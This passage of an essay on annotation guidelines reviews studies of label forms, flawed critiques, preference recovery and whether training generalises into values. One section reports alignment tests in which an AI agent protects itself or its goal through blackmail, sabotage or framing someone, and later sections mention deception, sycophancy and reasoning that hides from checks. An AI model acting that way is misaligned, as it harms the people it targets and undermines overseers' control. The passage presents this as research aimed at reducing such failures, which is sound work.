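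The same problem affects the trained models, where it is easier to overlook. Testing one model per guideline on 10,000 prompts can show that the two models differ, but a few unusual annotators or an unlucky training run could have caused the difference. A better design would split each group of annotators into, say, five teams and train a model on each team's critiques. If models from the same guideline differ from one another as much as they differ from the other guideline's models, the guideline had no clear effect.

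### Five forms for the same task

Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) used much of this design in *Annotation Sensitivity*, but with labels instead of critiques. They randomly assigned 917 US crowdworkers to five versions of a form for marking hate speech and offensive language in 3,000 tweets. All versions had the same definitions and examples, and differed only in the layout and order of the questions. Three people judged each tweet on each version. The table shows the share of judgments in which people marked each problem.

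| Form | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both categories on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Separate screens for each tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Separate screens for each tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

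Annotators reported the least when both categories were on one screen. They may have stopped after ticking one box, or concentrated too much on the difference between the categories. Kern and colleagues couldn't tell these explanations apart. An issue list with tick boxes has much the same layout, so it could also lead annotators to report less.

The team then trained BERT, a small language model, on the labels from each form, ten times per form with different random seeds. The models trained on single-screen labels were the worst at recognising offensive language, with an accuracy of 0.772 compared with 0.792 to 0.802 for the others (averaged over offensive and inoffensive tweets). Their predictions also agreed less with the other models' predictions (0.68 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement) than the other models' predictions agreed with one another (0.86 to 0.90).

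Training seems to have reduced other differences, however. For hate speech, the majority labels from different forms agreed at 0.48 to 0.60, but the models' predictions agreed at 0.75 to 0.84. Much of the disagreement in the labels was probably noise from individual annotators, which a model tends to average out. The models also did no better on test labels from their own form than on labels from other forms, which would be odd if each had learned its form's habits.

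The study didn't compare separate groups of annotators who used the same form, so some of the differences between models may come from who happened to be in each group. The ten training runs can't rule this out, because they all used the same labels. The study also didn't test the effect of wording, since the definitions never changed.

No form was clearly the best, and Kern and colleagues suggest collecting labels with several forms. The benchmark experiments by Parmar and colleagues give this idea some support. Their larger T5 model's gap on questions outside the instructions' pattern fell from 8.3% to 2.6% once the training data included such questions.

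### Damaging critiques on purpose

An experiment on video captions comes closer to testing the effect of a critique guideline. In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (Cen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model drafted detailed captions, experts critiqued them, and the model revised each caption until it was accurate. The team used about 15,000 sets of draft, critique and revision to train an open model, Qwen3-VL, to write captions, recognise the better of two captions and write critiques.

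They then had Gemini 2.5 Pro add one type of flaw at a time to the human critiques. To make critiques inaccurate, Gemini replaced a true point with a false one, or added a complaint about a caption that had no errors. To make them incomplete, it deleted a necessary correction. To remove the suggested fix, it changed comments like "the man is wearing black, not white" to "the man is not wearing white". The table shows how models trained on each version performed.

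| Critiques used in training | Writing captions | Choosing the better caption | Writing critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, after a second check | 18.2 | 89.8% | 41.7 |
| Human, before the second check | 14.8 | 73.1% | 35.7 |
| Human, with fixes removed | 13.4 | 67.2% | 32.9 |
| Human, made incomplete | 12.5 | 56.6% | 28.7 |
| Human, made inaccurate | 12.1 | 47.1% | 21.9 |
| Gemini's own, with the video | 12.7 | 62.0% | 26.2 |
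| Gemini's own, without the video | 10.9 | 44.5% | 21.1 |

The writing scores measure overlap with the wording of reference texts. Guessing would get 50% in the middle column. A model trained on captions alone, with no critiques or preference labels, scored 12.0 for captions, so the inaccurate critiques added almost nothing to the caption score.

The fixes matter most to someone writing a guideline, because many guidelines call only for a description of what is wrong. Removing the fix while leaving the complaint true lowered accuracy in choosing the better caption by more than 22 percentage points. The fall in the last column is less informative, because the reference critiques include fixes and a model that has learned to leave them out will overlap less with them.

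The results don't show that accuracy matters more than completeness, because one false point may simply do more damage than one deletion. The paper's main text also doesn't make clear whether the revised captions changed along with the critiques. If they did, worse captions account for part of the decline.

Some of the inaccurate critiques described faults in captions that had none, which a minimum length might encourage. But the same version also contained false corrections, so invented faults can't explain all of the damage. Gemini's edits only approximate a different guideline, since annotators who didn't have to suggest a fix might also look at the video less carefully.

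### Cheaper audits

Developers who can't afford to collect their data twice can still check parts of the process. For example, they can plant defects in some answers, choosing ones that aren't on the issue list, and count how many of these the annotators report. If annotators report 20 out of 100, the true rate is probably between about 13% and 29%. The test covers only the defects someone thought to plant, and these may be more obvious than natural ones. It also measures only the annotators, so the developer should give the trained critic the same answers, having kept them out of its training data.

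Another option is to show the answers to people who have no guideline and ask them only a question like "What, if anything, is wrong with this answer?" A complaint that only the guideline group makes may come from instruction bias. The guideline may also lead people to overlook problems, which could then appear only in the other group's complaints. Mahmoud and colleagues used a similar comparison to find the gap between judging with and without a rubric. But people without instructions have habits of their own, such as punishing refusals more than factual errors, so they aren't a neutral standard. Both groups may also miss the same defect.

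Ghafouri and colleagues recommend building consistency checks into datasets. Repeating a question in a later session can reveal that an annotator has no stable opinion, and rewording it without changing its meaning can reveal that the answer depended on the phrasing. Randomising the order of the options helps catch annotators who settle for the first acceptable one. The rewording check is in effect a small guideline swap within one person, and it adds only a few questions. But an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass all these checks, and so will a team that learned this reading from its guideline.

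### Recovering preferences from a dataset

Some audits can use judgments that annotators have already made. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for datasets in which annotators chose between two answers. The method represents the meaning of each answer as a list of numbers and subtracts one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds its input from a few active features, then learns 32 features that capture recurring differences between answers. About four of them apply to a typical pair. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes that feature in words, such as "uses emojis". The method keeps only descriptions that also fit the feature in new pairs.

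The last step estimates how each feature affects the choice:

Pr(first answer wins) = σ(α + β*z* + γ*ℓ*)

Here *z* is how much more strongly the first answer shows the feature, *ℓ* is the difference in word count, and σ turns any number into a probability. The constant α sets the baseline when *z* and *ℓ* are both zero, and γ accounts for any preference for longer or shorter answers. If β is positive, annotators tend to choose the answer that shows the feature more strongly.

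Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets. In votes by users of LMArena, a site for comparing models, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, often when the other answer was toxic. To test whether reward models learn this preference, the team reversed the choice in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and trained a reward model on the result. Reward models evidently do learn it, because the model's accuracy on a safety test where guessing gets 25% rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, with no significant loss on other tests.

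A preference recovered from data still needs interpreting. In a dataset called Community Alignment, annotators were 34 points less likely to choose an answer if it emphasised sustainability, although three quarters of them were politically centrist or left-leaning. Most of the prompts had nothing to do with the environment, so annotators were probably objecting to an irrelevant topic. A reward model trained on their choices might still learn to mark down sustainability where it is relevant.

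An earlier method, *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), uses language models to turn the choices in a dataset into written principles. Movva and colleagues' own method found more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences, including the preference against refusals in LMArena, which the earlier method missed. *From Weights to Words* (2026) addresses the related problem of editing a preference model's inferences in natural language.

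These methods can't recover a preference about a trait, such as flattery, if the two answers never differ in it. How the answers differ depends on how they were generated as well as on the guideline. Community Alignment and another dataset, PRISM, gave annotators the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differed mainly in style and willingness to engage. Community Alignment's came from one model prompted for diverse values and differed more in content, so the same instruction produced evidence about different preferences.

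Movva and colleagues' method is also unlikely to detect whether answers are correct, and the team left out questions with objectively right answers. The features it finds predict choices but may not cause them. In a guideline swap, however, a developer could run the method on both groups' choices and compare β for each feature. This might reveal effects of the guideline that nobody had thought to look for.

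### Does a list of defects become a value?

A model that makes fewer false claims on new prompts may have learned only a habit for that kind of prompt. A value has to hold across situations, so the test has to vary the situation as well as the topic.

Anthropic had this problem in tests where an AI agent can protect itself or reach its goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant resisted the temptation. Misbehaviour on the tests fell only from 22% to 15%. The team then produced new responses with extra instructions, such as to value honesty and transparency, and removed the instructions before training. The assistant behaved well in these responses too, but explained its ethical reasons more often. Misbehaviour fell to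 about 3%, and to about 1% with more data.

But training on scenarios like the tests didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Misbehaviour there did fall after training on a different dataset, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. This dataset matched the best result on the tests with 3 million tokens, about a twenty-eighth as much data, and the model trained on it did best in the audits.

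The reasons probably explain only part of this. The larger set of test-like scenarios in the audit comparison appears to have included reasons too. The advice data also covered a different kind of situation, so variety may matter just as much.

One step in preparing the advice data closely resembles revision under a critique guideline. Claude reread each conversation alongside the relevant section of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and rewrote the response to fit. Without this step, misbehaviour on the tests was 19%, not much better than before training. So a written standard can probably influence behaviour in situations it doesn't describe. But the team didn't report results for rewriting without the constitution, so some of the gain may come from the rewriting itself.

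Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found clearer limits in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. Their models chose ships for trading runs, either by price or by following a charter with seven clauses. The researchers first trained the models on documents about the charter, then on example decisions that demonstrated only five of the clauses. The models learned those five fully. On the other two, the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. The gains shrank when the documents described these two clauses without showing anyone follow them. A guideline's general principles may likewise have little effect if no critique applies them to a case.

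In another experiment, the cheapest ship also satisfied the charter in all 8,192 example decisions. In tests where the cheapest ship violated the charter, the model with charter training followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured price reduced this to 13%. In conversation, however, both versions of the model endorsed the charter about equally, so asking a model what it counts as a defect is a poor test of what it has learned.

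The effect of those 164 examples makes sense because they were the only ones that separated the two motives. Critiques can be ambiguous in the same way. If every manipulative answer in a dataset also contains a false claim, the critiques fit both an objection to manipulation and an objection to false claims. Including a few accurate but manipulative answers could determine which one the model learns to avoid, but a few critiques left over from an old guideline could teach it to avoid the wrong one.

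Training against specific failures can also generalise well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods for ten failures, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a held-out benchmark, in audits with longer conversations and on larger models. Each agent had to improve several benchmarks at once, which may have ruled out narrow fixes. But these results concern failures the training targeted, so they are weak evidence about defects nobody listed.

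Anthropic's own experience seems less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general remark, not an experimental result. Lindsey also reports that a recent Claude model is much better than earlier ones at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so the written reasoning is less useful for checking why a model avoided a defect.

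A model that avoids the listed defects only in familiar kinds of answers has learned the list, which seems too little to call a value. A stricter test gives the model a reason to abandon the good behaviour. Baines and colleagues raised the price of the ship that satisfied the charter. The model with 90% compliance kept choosing it, while the one that had seen the 164 conflicting examples increasingly gave it up. For flattery, a developer could check whether the model still avoids it when the user clearly hopes for praise.

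### Reasons and bare faults

A critique of the answer to the nurse could simply read, "The last sentence is manipulative." It could also explain that the sentence makes staying in her job sound timid, when she needs to decide whether four months of savings is enough. The same reasoning could apply to an answer that pressures a patient into surgery. If the critique gives only the label, a model has to work out from other examples what "manipulative" covers.

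*Teaching Claude Why* supports the longer version only indirectly, because the reasons there were in the assistant's own responses. A reason is mostly lost when a critique is reduced to a score, so guidelines could have revisers state the reason in the answer, for instance by explaining to the nurse why the four months matter.

When a caption gets a colour wrong, a fix such as "black, not white" is enough without a reason. But if a critique of manipulation gives only a fix, the model might just learn to delete one kind of sentence. It makes sense to ask annotators for a fix whenever they know one, and for a reason whenever the fault is a matter of judgment.

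A small experiment could directly test whether including reasons in critiques helps. A developer could copy a set of critiques and replace the reasons in the copy with neutral description of the same length. The answers, complaints and fixes would stay the same. After training a model on each version, the developer would count the defects in each model's answers in new situations, including defects that no critique mentioned. If reasons help a model learn a value and not just a list of defects, the model trained with them should produce fewer of the unmentioned defects too.
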